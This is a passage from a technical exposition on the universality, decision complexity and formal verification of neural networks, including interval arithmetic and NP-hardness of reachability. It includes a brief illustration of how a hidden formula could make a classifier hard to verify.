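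(x, y) → (x/2 + 1/2, 2y) if y < 1/2, and (x, y) → (x/2, 2y − 1) if y ≥ 1/2.

The first case turns a 0 into a 1, and the second turns a 1 into a 0. Cristopher Moore had shown that every Turing machine can be converted into a map of this type, which divides the square into finitely many cells and applies one linear formula plus a constant in each.

The network has one layer that holds the point, one that determines which cell the point is in, and one that contains the formulas for the cells. It runs in real time, and its designers set the weights without training. Carmantini and colleagues also extend Moore's maps so that a machine can replace a word with a longer or shorter one. This lets a network imitate simpler automata step by step, without first translating them into a Turing machine, which may need several steps for each step of the automaton.

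One of their examples generates the gaits of four-legged animals from a finite automaton. Another parses "garden-path" sentences, which lead a reader to a wrong analysis at first. They computed artificial brain potentials from this parser's activity and discuss them alongside those measured in human readers.

In such a network we can say which neurons carry out a given instruction, which is rarely possible for a trained network. The two coordinates still need enough digits to store the entire tape.

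### Four senses of "universal"

Turing's universal machine is a large part of why digital computers are so useful, since one device can do every task. Analogue computing usually requires a new machine for each task, and neural networks come in many architectures. In *Universal Analog Computation* (2025), Hornischer asks whether a universal analogue computer could exist, and finds four senses of "universal" in earlier work.

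| Sense | What a universal system U does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Turing universal | U simulates every Turing machine | Recurrent networks with rational weights, some cellular automata |
| Approximation universal | U approximates every system in its class to any precision | Rubel's differential equation, which has a solution close to any given continuous function |
| Embedding universal | U contains a copy of every system in its class | A system that contains every other system with the same notion of time |
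| Factor universal | Every system in the class is a simplified image of U | A system that maps onto every other system in which all orbits come close to every state |

Hornischer also lists the universal approximation theorems for neural networks under the second sense. These theorems show that for every continuous function and every tolerance, some feed-forward network comes within that tolerance of the function on a bounded range of inputs. Different functions may need different networks, so the theorems show that the family of networks is universal, not that any single network is. By contrast, Rubel's equation is a single equation with many solutions.

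The fourth sense depends on factors. A system Y is a factor of a system X if there is a continuous map f from the states of X onto the states of Y, called a factor map, such that Y has a transition from y to y′ exactly when X has a transition from some x to some x′ with f(x) = y and f(x′) = y′.

For the memory unit, we can let f send every state below 0.5 to "low" and every other state to "high". States never move between low and high, so the factor has two states, neither of which changes. This factor is the bit that the unit stores. (To make f continuous, we have to split the state 0.5 from the one immediately below it, as the dynamical domain does.) The unit is not a factor of the bit, because a map from only two states cannot reach all of the unit's states.

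The simulation by Siegelmann and Sontag is not quite a factor map, because only activations that encode stacks correspond to states of the Turing machine, and the network takes four steps for each step of the machine.

### A universal system that stops after one step

Hornischer considers systems with a compact, zero-dimensional state space whose rule may allow several next states or none. This class also has an equivalent description in domain theory. The main theorem is that the class contains a system U that is both universal and homogeneous, and that U is unique up to isomorphism. Universal means that every system in the class with at least one transition is a factor of U. Homogeneous means that if f and f′ are two factor maps from U to the same finite system, some symmetry of U turns one into the other.

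The proof uses Roland Fraïssé's method from model theory, which assembles one large, highly symmetric structure from all the finite ones. The rational numbers with their usual order are one such structure. They contain a copy of every finite order, and a symmetry of the rationals can move any copy to any other copy of the same order.

For the method to work, we must be able to combine two finite systems that share a factor. For example, a counter that cycles through 0 to 3 and another that cycles through 0 to 5 both have as a factor the two-state counter that alternates between even and odd. We combine them by forming all pairs of states with the same parity and letting both members of a pair move together. The 12 such pairs form a single cycle that has both counters as factors.

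To construct U, we start from a single state that leads to itself, which is a factor of every system with at least one transition. There are only countably many finite systems and factor maps between them, so we can list all possible combinations and carry them out in turn. Each stage has the previous one as a factor, and U is the limit of the stages. Every system in the class is also a limit of finite systems, so we can build a factor map from U to it stage by stage.

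Hornischer shows that no orbit of U has more than two states, so U's orbits are much simpler than we might expect. Let Y be the system with two states, a and b, whose only transition goes from a to b. Since U is universal, there is a factor map f from U to Y. Suppose U had an orbit x₀, x₁, x₂. Both x₀ and x₁ have a next state and b does not, so f must send both to a. But then Y would need a transition from a to a, and it has none.

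This is possible because a factor map only has to match single transitions. The memory unit moves from 0.4 to 0.3 and then to 0.1. U has a transition from a state that stands for 0.4 to a state that stands for 0.3, where it stops. A different state that also stands for 0.3 has a transition to one that stands for 0.1. Every Turing machine is a factor of U in the same way, and Hornischer counts U as Turing universal in this sense. But you couldn't run a program on U by setting a starting state and waiting, because U would stop after the first step.

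### Why deterministic systems need a restriction

If both systems are deterministic, a factor map does preserve entire runs, because f(T(x)) = S(f(x)) holds at every step. A universal deterministic system would therefore be much closer to a universal computer, but Hornischer proves that none exists. The proof uses two results by Udayan Darji and Étienne Matheron. The first is that no single system on a compact metric space has all rotations of the circle as factors. The second is that every deterministic system on such a space, including each rotation, is a factor of a zero-dimensional one. A universal zero-dimensional system would thus have every rotation as a factor, which the first result rules out.

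Nondeterministic systems in which every state has at least one next state therefore have no universal system either. If they had one, its infinite orbits would form a universal deterministic system.

Fraïssé's method fails here because finite deterministic systems are too simple to serve as building blocks. Consider the infinite sequences of 0s and 1s, with the rule that deletes the first symbol, and suppose f is a factor map from this system to a finite deterministic one with rule S. Because f is continuous and has finitely many values, f(z) depends only on the first k symbols of z, for some k. Deleting the first symbol of 000… leaves it unchanged, so its image p satisfies S(p) = p. If we put k zeros in front of any sequence z, the new sequence also has image p. After k steps it becomes z, so f(z) = S^k(p) = p. Since f is onto, the finite system has only one state.

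Shift spaces do work as building blocks. A shift space is a closed set of infinite sequences over a finite alphabet, such that deleting the first symbol of any sequence in the set gives a sequence that is also in the set. For example, if we record which of the memory unit's four cells its state is in at each step, the possible records form a shift space. Every deterministic system in the class is a limit of shift spaces, and we can combine two shift spaces that share a factor. But there are uncountably many shift spaces, so no countable list contains them all.

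Hornischer therefore selects a countable collection of shift spaces and admits only the systems that are limits of these. One choice is the shifts of finite type, each of which consists of all sequences that avoid a finite list of forbidden words. The memory unit's records are an example, since they avoid ten two-letter words, such as AB and CA, and are otherwise unrestricted. The other choice is the sofic shifts, each of which is the set of label sequences along infinite paths in a finite labelled graph. They correspond roughly to the languages that finite automata recognise. The sequences with an even number of 0s between any two successive 1s form a sofic shift that is not of finite type, because the forbidden blocks of 0s can be arbitrarily long.

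Sofic proshifts are the limits of sofic shifts. They include systems that are not themselves shift spaces, such as a counter with infinitely many digits that adds 1 at each step. Hornischer proves that the class of sofic proshifts has a unique universal and homogeneous member, which is also the universal member of the smaller class built from shifts of finite type. The same system is universal for both classes because every sofic shift is a factor of a shift of finite type.

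The memory unit, with its boundaries split, belongs to this class. Each time the cells are halved, the resulting records contain no pair from a finite list of forbidden pairs, and the unit is the limit of these records. Each of its orbits is therefore the image of a complete orbit of the universal proshift.

Many Turing machines do not belong to it, however. Suppose a machine shuttles back and forth between two marks on its tape, crossing the n blank cells between them each way. A finite graph cannot store arbitrarily large values of n, so the machine's possible records do not form a sofic shift. But recording any sofic proshift with finitely many symbols does produce a sofic shift, because the record depends on only one stage of the limit. The shuttling machine is therefore not a factor of the universal proshift.

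### Shadowing and rounding errors

The universal proshift has the shadowing property, which means that a run with a small enough error at every step stays close to some true orbit forever. Precisely, for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that any sequence x₀, x₁, x₂, … with each xₙ₊₁ within δ of T(xₙ) stays within ε of some true orbit at every step.

Suppose the memory unit starts at 0.501. The exact next state is 0.502, but an error of −0.001 returns it to 0.501 at every step. The true orbit from 0.501 climbs to 1, so the faulty run is soon far from it. However, the faulty run always stays within 0.001 of a different true orbit, the one that remains at 0.5. Shadowing may be good enough for statistical questions, such as how often a system visits a region, but it does not guarantee which bit the unit will store.

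Shadowing can also extend the universal approximation theorem, which covers only a single application of a system's rule, to long runs. If a network computes the rule to within δ, each run of the network is a run of the system with a small error at every step. If the system has the shadowing property and the network is accurate enough, each of these runs stays close to a true orbit.

A neuron that keeps its activation unchanged, with the rule T(x) = x on the interval from 0 to 1, lacks the property. All its orbits are constant. If each step adds an error of 0.0001, the activation drifts from 0 to 1 in 10,000 steps, and no constant orbit stays close to it throughout. With a smaller error, the activation takes more steps but still reaches 1.

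A theorem by Chris Good and Jonathan Meddaugh implies that every limit of shifts of finite type, in the sense used here, has the shadowing property. Other sofic proshifts can lack it. For example, in the shift with even blocks of 0s, an error far along the sequence can join two permitted pieces into a block with an odd number of 0s, which no true orbit contains.

The theorem even covers the rule T(x) = x on a zero-dimensional space, where the drift cannot happen. In such a space, states are close only if they lie in the same cell of a fine division, so sufficiently small errors never move the system into another cell. If we split the interval at its boundaries, a step from 0.49999 to 0.50001 counts as large. Rounding on a real computer can easily cause such a step, so a proof of shadowing for the split system does not rule out drift in the original neuron.

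### Could anyone use a universal system?

A program could in principle construct the nondeterministic system U stage by stage, producing each stage as a finite table, because there are finitely many systems of each size and combining two of them is a finite calculation. For the universal proshift, Hornischer leaves questions about computability to future work and suggests looking for a concrete description to add to the proof that it exists.

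To program the network with 886 neurons, we encode a program and feed it in as input. To use U to simulate a system Y, we need a factor map from U to Y, and the theorem shows only that one exists. Most of the information about Y would be in that map, much as the interpretation supplied most of the computation when a rock's temperatures ran P. The symmetry of U doesn't help us choose a map, because for a finite Y all the factor maps are equivalent.

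Neither system is a known kind of neural network. The construction provides no neurons or weights, and each state of U consists of one state chosen from each of infinitely many finite tables, with all the choices consistent with one another. An ordinary network whose activations range over intervals is outside the class unless we modify its state space. Hornischer also notes that U has no associated real-valued functions, so it cannot approximate a given function as a neural network can. He leaves open whether U counts as an analogue computer.

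In Hornischer's nondeterministic description, and with a suitably adapted state space, training also becomes a factor of U. This does not obviously contradict the "no free lunch" theorems, which state that no learning algorithm is best for every problem. A factor map only matches U's single steps with those of a training process, and does not give U a way to receive data or improve at a task. Hornischer leaves the exact relation between the two results open.

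## How hard is it to decide what a network will do?

Running a feed-forward network on one input takes about one multiplication and one addition per weight. Deciding a property of the network, such as whether any input in a given set produces an output above 0.9, usually can't be done by running it on every input, because the set usually contains infinitely many. Networks often have short runs and long proofs, unlike the program P, which had long runs and a short proof.

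The basic decision problem is reachability, which is to decide whether some allowed input produces an output in a given set. A Hoare triple {φ}N{ψ} about a network N is true exactly when no input in φ produces an output outside ψ, so an algorithm for reachability also decides Hoare triples.

### A logical formula inside a ReLU network

NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a certificate that a program can check in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size. One such problem, 3SAT, is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables in a formula makes the formula true. The formula joins clauses by "and", and each clause joins three literals (variables or their negations) by "or". Every problem in NP translates into 3SAT in polynomial time, and nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for 3SAT. A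 problem is NP-hard if 3SAT translates into it in polynomial time, and NP-complete if it is also in NP.

To translate 3SAT into reachability, we give the network one input xᵢ between 0 and 1 for each variable. The literal "Xᵢ" has the value xᵢ, and "not Xᵢ" has the value 1 − xᵢ. If s is the sum of a clause's three literals, the network computes

1 − relu(1 − s),

where relu replaces negative numbers with 0. If all inputs are 0 or 1, the result is 0 when the clause is false and 1 when it is true. For example, the clause "not X₁ or X₂ or not X₃" gives 0 on the input (1, 0, 1) and 1 on the input (1, 0, 0).

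Inputs between 0 and 1 would spoil this. If every input is 0.5, every clause has s = 1.5 and the result 1, even if no assignment satisfies the formula. We therefore also compute x − relu(2x − 1) for each input. This equals x up to 0.5 and 1 − x from there on, so between 0 and 1 it is zero only at the two ends. The output of the whole network is

y = −Σ relu(1 − s) − Σ (x − relu(2x − 1)),

with the first sum over the clauses and the second over the inputs. No term can push y above 0, so y ≥ 0 exactly when every input is 0 or 1 and every clause is true. A fast algorithm for reachability would therefore solve 3SAT fast.

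This network has one hidden layer, with 2n + m ReLU neurons for n variables and m clauses. It slightly rearranges the network that *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) uses to prove that one hidden layer and one output are enough for NP-hardness. The paper also corrects an earlier proof by Guy Katz and colleagues, in which the construction meant to force the inputs to 0 or 1 also allowed 0.5.

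A margin of error doesn't make the problem easier. Suppose every clause has three different variables and we ask only for y > −1. Rounding each input to 0 or 1 changes a clause's sum s by at most the total distance its three inputs move. Since y > −1, that distance and the clause's shortfall, relu(1 − s), add up to less than 1. The rounded sum is therefore a whole number above 0, so it is at least 1. This is true of every clause, so the rounded inputs satisfy the formula.

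Restricting the weights does not help either. Sälzer and Lange show that, for any negative rational a and positive rational b, reachability remains NP-hard for networks whose weights and biases are all a, 0 or b. Their networks still grow with the formula. If we put a fixed limit on the number of ReLU neurons, reachability can be solved in polynomial time, for a reason that also explains why the general problem is in NP.

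### Certificates and counterexamples

A ReLU neuron is either active, and passes its input on, or inactive, and outputs 0. Once we fix which neurons are active, the network computes a linear function, and the conditions on inputs, neurons and outputs are all linear inequalities. Linear programming finds a solution, or shows that there is none, in polynomial time, so the list of active neurons is the certificate for a "yes" answer.

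The memory unit, for instance, computes relu(2x − 0.5) − relu(2x − 1.5). To find out whether a state between 0.3 and 0.4 can lead to 0.6 or above in one step, we check each pattern of active and inactive neurons. If only the first neuron is active, the next state is 2x − 0.5, which is at least 0.6 only when x is at least 0.55. Both neurons are active only when x is at least 0.75, and both are inactive only when x is at most 0.25, so no state between 0.3 and 0.4 leads to 0.6 or above. With N neurons there are up to 2ᴺ patterns, so a fixed limit on N also limits the number of linear programs.

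Katz and colleagues proposed using the input as the certificate. But an input is a list of real numbers, and they did not explain why a suitable one should have few enough digits to write down. Sälzer and Lange get a bound on its size from linear programming, where any solvable problem with rational coefficients has a solution of polynomial size.

Counterexamples to a safety claim therefore have short certificates. A safety claim is true only if all patterns fail, and nobody knows a short certificate for that in general. The lecture notes *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) make this precise with a logic that combines linear inequalities and statements of the form "N maps x to y". Robustness, fairness and the equivalence of two networks can each be written as a statement that no counterexample exists. Deciding such statements for ReLU networks is coNP-complete, so deciding whether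 a counterexample exists is NP-complete. The full logic can also express statements that alternate between "every" and "some", such as "every output comes from some input". The full logic is still decidable for ReLU networks, because each formula can be translated into arithmetic with real numbers, addition and comparison.

Considering only questions about a single output loses no generality. If a and b are two outputs, −relu(−a) − relu(−b) is at least 0 exactly when a and b both are, so two extra neurons can replace an "and" in the requirement. In *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem*, Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023) use such neurons to turn any combination of linear inequalities into a test of whether one output can reach 0. The network grows only in proportion to the length of the requirement.

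### Smooth activations and the exponential function

The argument for NP relies on the linear pieces of a ReLU network. Two other common activation functions, the sigmoid eˣ/(eˣ + 1) and the hyperbolic tangent tanh, have no linear pieces, and nobody knows whether any algorithm can decide reachability exactly for networks that use them.

Isac and colleagues connect this gap to Alfred Tarski's exponential function problem, which has been open since the 1950s. Tarski proved that an algorithm can decide whether any statement about the real numbers is true, provided the statement uses only addition, multiplication, comparison and the usual logical words. The problem is whether an algorithm can still do this when the statements may also use eˣ.

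If it is, we can verify sigmoid networks. A neuron with y = sigmoid(x) satisfies (eˣ + 1) · y = eˣ, so we can rewrite any question about the network as a statement for Tarski's algorithm. The same trick works for tanh.

The opposite direction is harder, because the network has to express exponentials and products although its layers only form weighted sums. The proof uses the fact that we can read a constraint backwards. If we require sigmoid(a) = x, then a is the inverse sigmoid of x. For x between 0 and 1,

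sigmoid⁻¹(x) = ln x − ln(1 − x) and 2 tanh⁻¹(x) = ln(1 + x) − ln(1 − x).

Subtracting the second from the first leaves ln x − ln(1 + x). A third activation function, NLReLU, computes ln(relu(x) + 1), and adding it leaves ln x. The network can therefore express logarithms, exponentials (by inverting the logarithm) and products, since ln(ab) = ln a + ln b.

So for networks that may use all of these functions, verification is decidable if and only if Tarski's problem has a positive answer. But the proof depends on NLReLU, which few people use. Verification might be decidable for networks with only sigmoid and tanh even if Tarski's problem has a negative answer. Isac and colleagues cite a proof that it is decidable for sigmoid networks with a single hidden layer.

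The difficulty comes entirely from borderline cases. If the inputs fill a closed, bounded box, we can compute the largest possible output to as many digits as we like. If that maximum is 0.001 or −0.001, a few digits are enough to tell whether the output can reach 0. If it is exactly 0, no number of digits is enough, just as shrinking intervals around 1 could never show whether a number was greater than 1. With a fixed tolerance, the problem becomes decidable and NP-complete for every activation function with a bounded slope, according to earlier work that Isac and colleagues cite.

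### Recurrent networks

If a recurrent network runs for a fixed number of steps, we can treat it as a feed-forward network with one copy of its layers for each step. This no longer works when the number of steps has no limit. Siegelmann and Sontag's networks, which store stacks in the digits of their activations, can simulate any Turing machine, and a designated neuron changes from 0 to 1 if the machine halts. No algorithm can decide whether this neuron ever reaches 1, because such an algorithm would solve the halting problem. One of these networks, with 886 neurons, simulates a universal Turing machine, so the problem is undecidable even for that single network when only the input varies.

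A question about a network can be undecidable even when every run ends. Bollig proves this for the question of whether a network's final output reaches a threshold on some finite string of input letters. The proof starts from Post's correspondence problem, a classic undecidable problem. We assign two words of 0s and 1s to each letter and ask whether some string of letters spells the same thing both ways. Suppose the letter a stands for 10 in the first assignment and 101 in the second, while b stands for 11 and 1. Then the string ab spells 1011 in both.

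A network can store each spelling as a binary fraction, with the newest digit first. To append a word of length k, it divides the old fraction by 2ᵏ and adds the new word's fraction. On the input ab, the first fraction goes from 0 to 0.25 to 0.8125, and the second from 0 to 0.625 to 0.8125. If the two fractions are p and q, then (1 + p − q)/2 is ½ exactly when p = q. If every word starts with 1, no fraction ends in a 0 that could get lost, so equal fractions mean equal spellings. Bollig builds this from probabilistic automata, which a ReLU network can simulate, and extends the result from "equal to ½" to "at least ½" and "above ½".

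A similar result holds for state space models, which also process a sequence by updating a state. *The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models* (2025) proves, by reduction from the halting problem, that no algorithm can decide in general whether such a model accepts at least one input. The problem becomes decidable under two restrictions motivated by practice.

Each of these undecidability proofs requires activations or sequences without a size limit. On a real computer, precision is fixed. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) gives a typical definition, in which all parameters and intermediate values belong to one finite set that does not grow with the length of the input, and every operation rounds its result back into that set. A recurrent network with k neurons of b bits each then has 2ᵏᵇ states. Running it without input for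 that many steps settles whether it ever reaches a given state, as with any computer with finite memory.

With 886 neurons of 32 bits, however, the number of states has more than 8,500 digits. The checker needs to store only the current state and a step counter, each of which takes kb bits. This puts the problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. The problem stays in PSPACE if the network also receives inputs. A program can then guess the inputs one at a time, and Walter Savitch proved that any problem solvable by guessing in polynomial memory can also be solved in polynomial memory without guessing. Conversely, a network with a few neurons per tape cell can simulate any Turing machine that stays within a limited stretch of tape, so the problem is as hard as anything in PSPACE, a class that contains NP and is probably larger.

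Rounding can make feed-forward networks harder to verify too. Isac and colleagues cite a proof that verifying quantized networks, whose values are strings of bits, is PSPACE-hard when the requirements may refer to those bits. The hardness result must depend on a compact description of the problem, because if the description lists every bit separately, an input is a short certificate and the problem is in NP.

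### Transformers and graph networks

A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, uses attention: at each position it computes weights for other positions and averages information from them, rather than compressing the earlier text into a state of fixed size. Bollig names decidability for transformers as an area for future research. For fixed precision, *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) shows that two basic questions are EXPSPACE-complete, namely whether a transformer accepts any string at all and whether two transformers accept the same strings. Both questions are therefore decidable, but answering them may need an amount of memory exponential in the size of the transformer. EXPSPACE-complete problems have been proved intractable, which nobody has done for NP-complete problems.

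The proof of the upper bound uses linear temporal logic (LTL), which describes sequences with operators such as "next" and "until". Bergsträßer and colleagues convert any fixed-precision transformer into an LTL formula that is at most exponentially longer. The best earlier translation was doubly exponential. A checker can decide whether some string satisfies an LTL formula using memory polynomial in the formula's length, so the whole procedure needs at most exponential memory in the size of the transformer.

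Their lower bound uses the fact that transformers can describe some sets of strings very briefly. For some of these sets, the smallest equivalent recurrent network is exponentially larger than the transformer, and the smallest equivalent finite automaton is doubly exponentially larger. Verifying such a transformer by first converting it to an automaton would require building an automaton of at least that size.

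Graph networks compute an activation for each node of a graph, such as each atom of a molecule, from the activations of neighbouring nodes. A guarantee usually has to cover graphs of every size, so the number of cases may be unbounded. Isac and colleagues mention a proof that verification is undecidable for certain graph networks.

| Network | Question | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward, with a fixed limit on the number of ReLU neurons | Reachability | Polynomial time |
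| Feed-forward, ReLU | Reachability | NP-complete |
| Feed-forward, sigmoid or tanh | Reachability, exactly | Unknown; decidable if real arithmetic with eˣ is |
| Feed-forward, any activation with bounded slope | Reachability within a tolerance | NP-complete |
| Recurrent, fixed precision | Does it ever reach a given state? | PSPACE-complete |
| Recurrent, unbounded precision | Does it ever reach a given state? | Undecidable |
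| State space model, unrestricted | Does it accept any input? | Undecidable |
| Transformer, fixed precision | Does it accept any string? | EXPSPACE-complete |
| Some graph networks | Verification | Undecidable |

### What can a network compute in polynomial time?

Complexity theory also covers what a network can compute within a given number of steps. In polynomial time, networks with rational weights can compute the same functions as Turing machines. A Turing machine can simulate such a network with only polynomial slowdown because the exact activations gain a limited number of digits at each step, and the stack construction lets a network simulate a Turing machine.

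Networks can compute more with real weights, because a single weight can hold infinitely many bits. Siegelmann and Sontag proved in 1994 that networks with real weights can solve in polynomial time exactly the problems in the class P/poly. A problem is in P/poly if a machine can solve it in polynomial time with the help of a polynomial-length advice string that depends only on the input's length. Some undecidable problems are in P/poly. One example is deciding whether the nth program halts, where the input is a row of n ones. There is only one input of each length, so one bit of advice is enough to give the answer.

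A network can keep all this advice in one weight, encoded as a stack whose nth bit is 1 if the nth program halts. To check whether the nth program halts, the network pops n − 1 bits and reads the next. Conversely, each step of a network magnifies an error in the weights by at most a constant factor, so the result after t steps depends only on a number of leading digits proportional to t. A Turing machine that receives those digits as advice can do the same computation. In practice, nobody could find the right digits for a weight that encodes which programs halt.

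Noise removes this advantage and more. In the stack code, two stacks that differ only in the fourth bit have values 2/4⁴, or about 0.008, apart. If every step adds an error of up to 0.01, the network can no longer read that bit reliably. Wolfgang Maass and Pekka Orponen proved in 1998 that, under many kinds of noise, a network with bounded activations that must answer reliably can recognise no more than a finite automaton can.

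How well a memory unit retains a bit depends on the noise. A unit that has settled at 0 keeps its bit forever if the error per step stays below 0.25, because the next step undoes the error. Bell-shaped noise has no upper limit, so each step has a small chance of flipping the bit, and eventually the state contains almost no information about what the unit once stored.

For systems that change continuously, it isn't obvious how to measure running time at all. Consider a point that moves around a circle of radius 1 according to the equations

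x′ = −ky, y′ = kx.

A point moving around the unit circle at speed k completes n turns in 2πn/k units of time. We can make the same motion as fast as we like by raising k, so a bound on time alone means little. The length of the path, 2πn, doesn't depend on k. *Polynomial Time Corresponds to Solutions of Polynomial Ordinary Differential Equations* (Bournez, Graça and Pouly, 2016) uses length as the measure and shows that the problems a Turing machine can solve in polynomial time are those that systems of differential equations with polynomial right-hand sides can solve along curves of polynomial length.

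Equations of this type can describe some neural networks. If a neuron outputs z = tanh(u), then z′ = (1 − z²)u′, so we can describe a continuous-time tanh network using only polynomials if we treat z as an additional variable. As with the circle, just running such a network faster gives no advantage.

### Which logic matches an architecture?

Descriptive complexity characterises a class of problems by the logic that can express them instead of by the time or memory needed to solve them. For neural networks, it characterises the properties of the input that an architecture can recognise with at least one choice of weights.

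*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) notes that transformers with a constant number of bits of precision can't spread their attention evenly over long strings, because the weight 1/n for a string of length n eventually rounds to 0. They can then solve only problems in AC⁰, the class solvable by circuits of constant depth and polynomial size with "and", "or" and "not" gates. Even a logarithmic number of intermediate reasoning steps does not take them beyond AC⁰. Researchers therefore often assume that the number of bits grows with the logarithm of the string's length.

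AC⁰ excludes some simple tasks, such as deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an even number of 1s. A recurrent network can do this with one stored bit h and the rule h → relu(h − u) + relu(u − h), which flips h whenever the input u is 1. Fixed-precision transformers can't, yet in the worst case they are harder to verify than fixed-precision recurrent networks. What an architecture can compute doesn't reliably predict how hard it is to verify, because the difficulty also depends on how compactly the architecture can express a computation.

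Other results match transformers with logics exactly. Bollig cites a 2024 proof by Andy Yang, David Chiang and Dana Angluin about transformers in which each position attends to a single other position, and only in one direction. These transformers recognise exactly the star-free languages, which are the sets of strings that LTL can define. For example, LTL can define the set of strings in which every a has a b somewhere after it, but not the set in which the number of 1s is even.

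For graph networks the corresponding logic is graded modal logic, which can count neighbours, as in "at least three neighbours are red". Pablo Barceló and colleagues proved in 2020 that, of the node properties definable in first-order logic, a standard kind of graph network can express exactly those that graded modal logic can. Such a network can't express a property like "the node lies on a triangle", because the messages a node receives from its neighbours don't determine whether two of those neighbours are connected.

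### Are trained networks hard cases?

If P ≠ NP, an NP-hardness result means that no algorithm is both fast and correct on every network in an infinite family. Sälzer and Lange point out that practical networks easily meet the conditions under which reachability is NP-hard. Using shallow networks or simple weights therefore doesn't avoid this hardness. But the result doesn't show that any particular trained network is a hard case, and training is not designed to encode difficult formulas.

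How hard it is to verify a ReLU network depends largely on how many neurons could be either active or inactive on the inputs being considered. Suppose a rough calculation shows that 9,980 of 10,000 neurons are always active or always inactive on images very close to a given one. The other 20 leave 2²⁰ possible patterns, each requiring one linear program. That makes about a million linear programs, which a computer can solve. If 60 neurons could be either active or inactive on a larger set of images, there are over 10¹⁸ patterns. So the same network can be easy to verify for small changes to an image but practically impossible to verify this way for larger ones. Practical solvers, described in the next section, try to rule out many patterns at once.

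The worst case is more worrying if we don't trust whoever supplied the weights. Let y be the output of the network that encodes a formula. Then relu(y + 0.5) is zero unless the inputs, after rounding, satisfy the formula. Someone could choose a formula whose solution only they know and add these neurons to an ordinary classifier so that it misbehaves only on inputs that encode a solution. A verifier would have to solve the formula to find such an input.

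Undecidability doesn't strictly apply to a network on a real computer, because it has finitely many states, but checking them all is impractical when their number has thousands of digits. As with programs, however, a proof about one network doesn't have to cover every network, and a sound method is allowed to leave some questions unanswered.

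## How are bounds on a trained network's output proved?

For a single pass through a fixed network, sound verification methods usually compute an enclosure, a set that contains every output the network can produce from a given set of inputs. If the enclosure lies within the set of acceptable outputs, the network meets the requirement. If it doesn't, either the network violates the requirement or the enclosure is too large.

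Verification requires someone to specify which outputs are acceptable. Bollig notes that defining when a picture shows a dog is extremely hard, and that if we could do it, we would probably not need a neural network. Most specifications therefore require less, for example that small changes to one particular image leave its label unchanged.

### Sets instead of numbers

Abstract interpretation runs a computation on sets of values instead of single values. Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced it in 1977 for ordinary programs. To keep the sets manageable, each step replaces its result with a larger set of a simple shape. The simplest choice is a box, which has one interval for each neuron. Interval arithmetic then needs only a few rules:

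[a, b] + [c, d] = [a + c, b + d]

[a, b] − [c, d] = [a − d, b − c]

relu([a, b]) = [relu(a), relu(b)]

Each rule gives an interval that contains every possible result of the operation. The interval at the end of the network therefore contains every possible output, so the method is sound.

We can write the memory unit as relu(2x − 0.5) − relu(2x − 1.5). Suppose the state x is between 0.7 and 0.9. By interval arithmetic, the first neuron is in [0.9, 1.3]. The second receives an input in [−0.1, 0.3], so its value is in [0, 0.3]. Subtracting gives [0.6, 1.3]. The true range is [0.9, 1], so the enclosure is correct but seven times as wide as the true range. It is too wide because interval arithmetic doesn't take into account that both neurons receive the same x. An output of 0.6 would require the first neuron to be at 0.9, which needs x = 0.7, while the second was at 0.3, which needs x = 0.9.

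The same function can also be written as 1 − relu(1 − relu(2x − 0.5)). The inner neuron is again in [0.9, 1.3]. Subtracting it from 1 gives [−0.3, 0.1], the outer relu turns this into [0, 0.1], and the output is in [0.9, 1], which is the exact range. The two networks compute the same function, so they have the same denotation, but their interval semantics differ. The bounds that interval arithmetic can prove therefore depend on how we write the function.

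### What can intervals certify?

The second version of the memory unit has two hidden layers, and no ReLU network with a single hidden layer can match its interval bounds. The unit's output is constant for x below 0.25 and for x above 0.75. With one hidden layer, the output can bend at 0.25 only if a neuron switches on or off there. That neuron is active either everywhere below 0.25 or everywhere above it, so it is active on one of the two flat stretches. Other neurons must cancel its changes on that stretch, but interval arithmetic treats the neurons as independent. It therefore does not account for the cancellation, and the enclosure there is wider than the single true value.

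A deeper network can avoid such losses for any continuous function. Maximilian Baader, Matthew Mirman and Martin Vechev proved in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (2020) that, for every continuous function on a bounded region and every tolerance, there is a ReLU network whose interval bounds are within that tolerance of the function's true range on every box. The theorem does not imply that training will find such a network.

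*The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (2021), by the same three researchers, proves that for any network that correctly classifies three points, there is a true statement about its behaviour around these points that interval arithmetic cannot prove. The two theorems are compatible because in the first we choose the network after fixing the function and the tolerance, while in the second we choose the statement after fixing the network.

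Developers can include interval bounds in the training loss. Training then favours weights that make the network easier to certify, though the network is usually somewhat less accurate as a result.

### Tighter enclosures and case splits

For a network that someone else has trained, we need enclosures that record how the neurons depend on each other. One option is to bound each neuron's value by linear functions of the input.

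In the first version of the memory unit, with x between 0.7 and 0.9, the first neuron is always active and equals 2x − 0.5. The second receives z = 2x − 1.5, which is between −0.1 and 0.3. On that range, relu(z) lies on or above the line z and on or below the line 0.75z + 0.075, which joins the two ends of its graph. We subtract the second neuron, so its lower line gives an upper bound on the output:

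(2x − 0.5) − (2x − 1.5) = 1.

The upper line gives a lower bound of 0.5x + 0.55, which is at least 0.9. The result is [0.9, 1], the true range. The x cancels because the bounds are still formulas in x when we subtract them.

Zonotopes are another common enclosure and take less computation than general polytopes. They represent each neuron's value as a centre plus multiples of shared error terms. We write x as 0.8 + 0.1e, with e between −1 and 1. The second neuron adds an error term e′, and the output becomes 0.9875 + 0.05e − 0.0375e′, which lies in [0.9, 1.075]. This is slightly wider than the true range but much narrower than [0.6, 1.3].

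Linear bounds are not always exact either. If x is between 0.1 and 0.9, each neuron can be active or inactive, and the best linear bounds on the output are about −0.056 and 1.056 instead of 0 and 1. Splitting the problem into two cases gives the exact bounds. If the second neuron is active, x is at least 0.75 and the output is 1. If it is inactive, x is at most 0.75 and the output is relu(2x − 0.5), which lies between 0 and 1.

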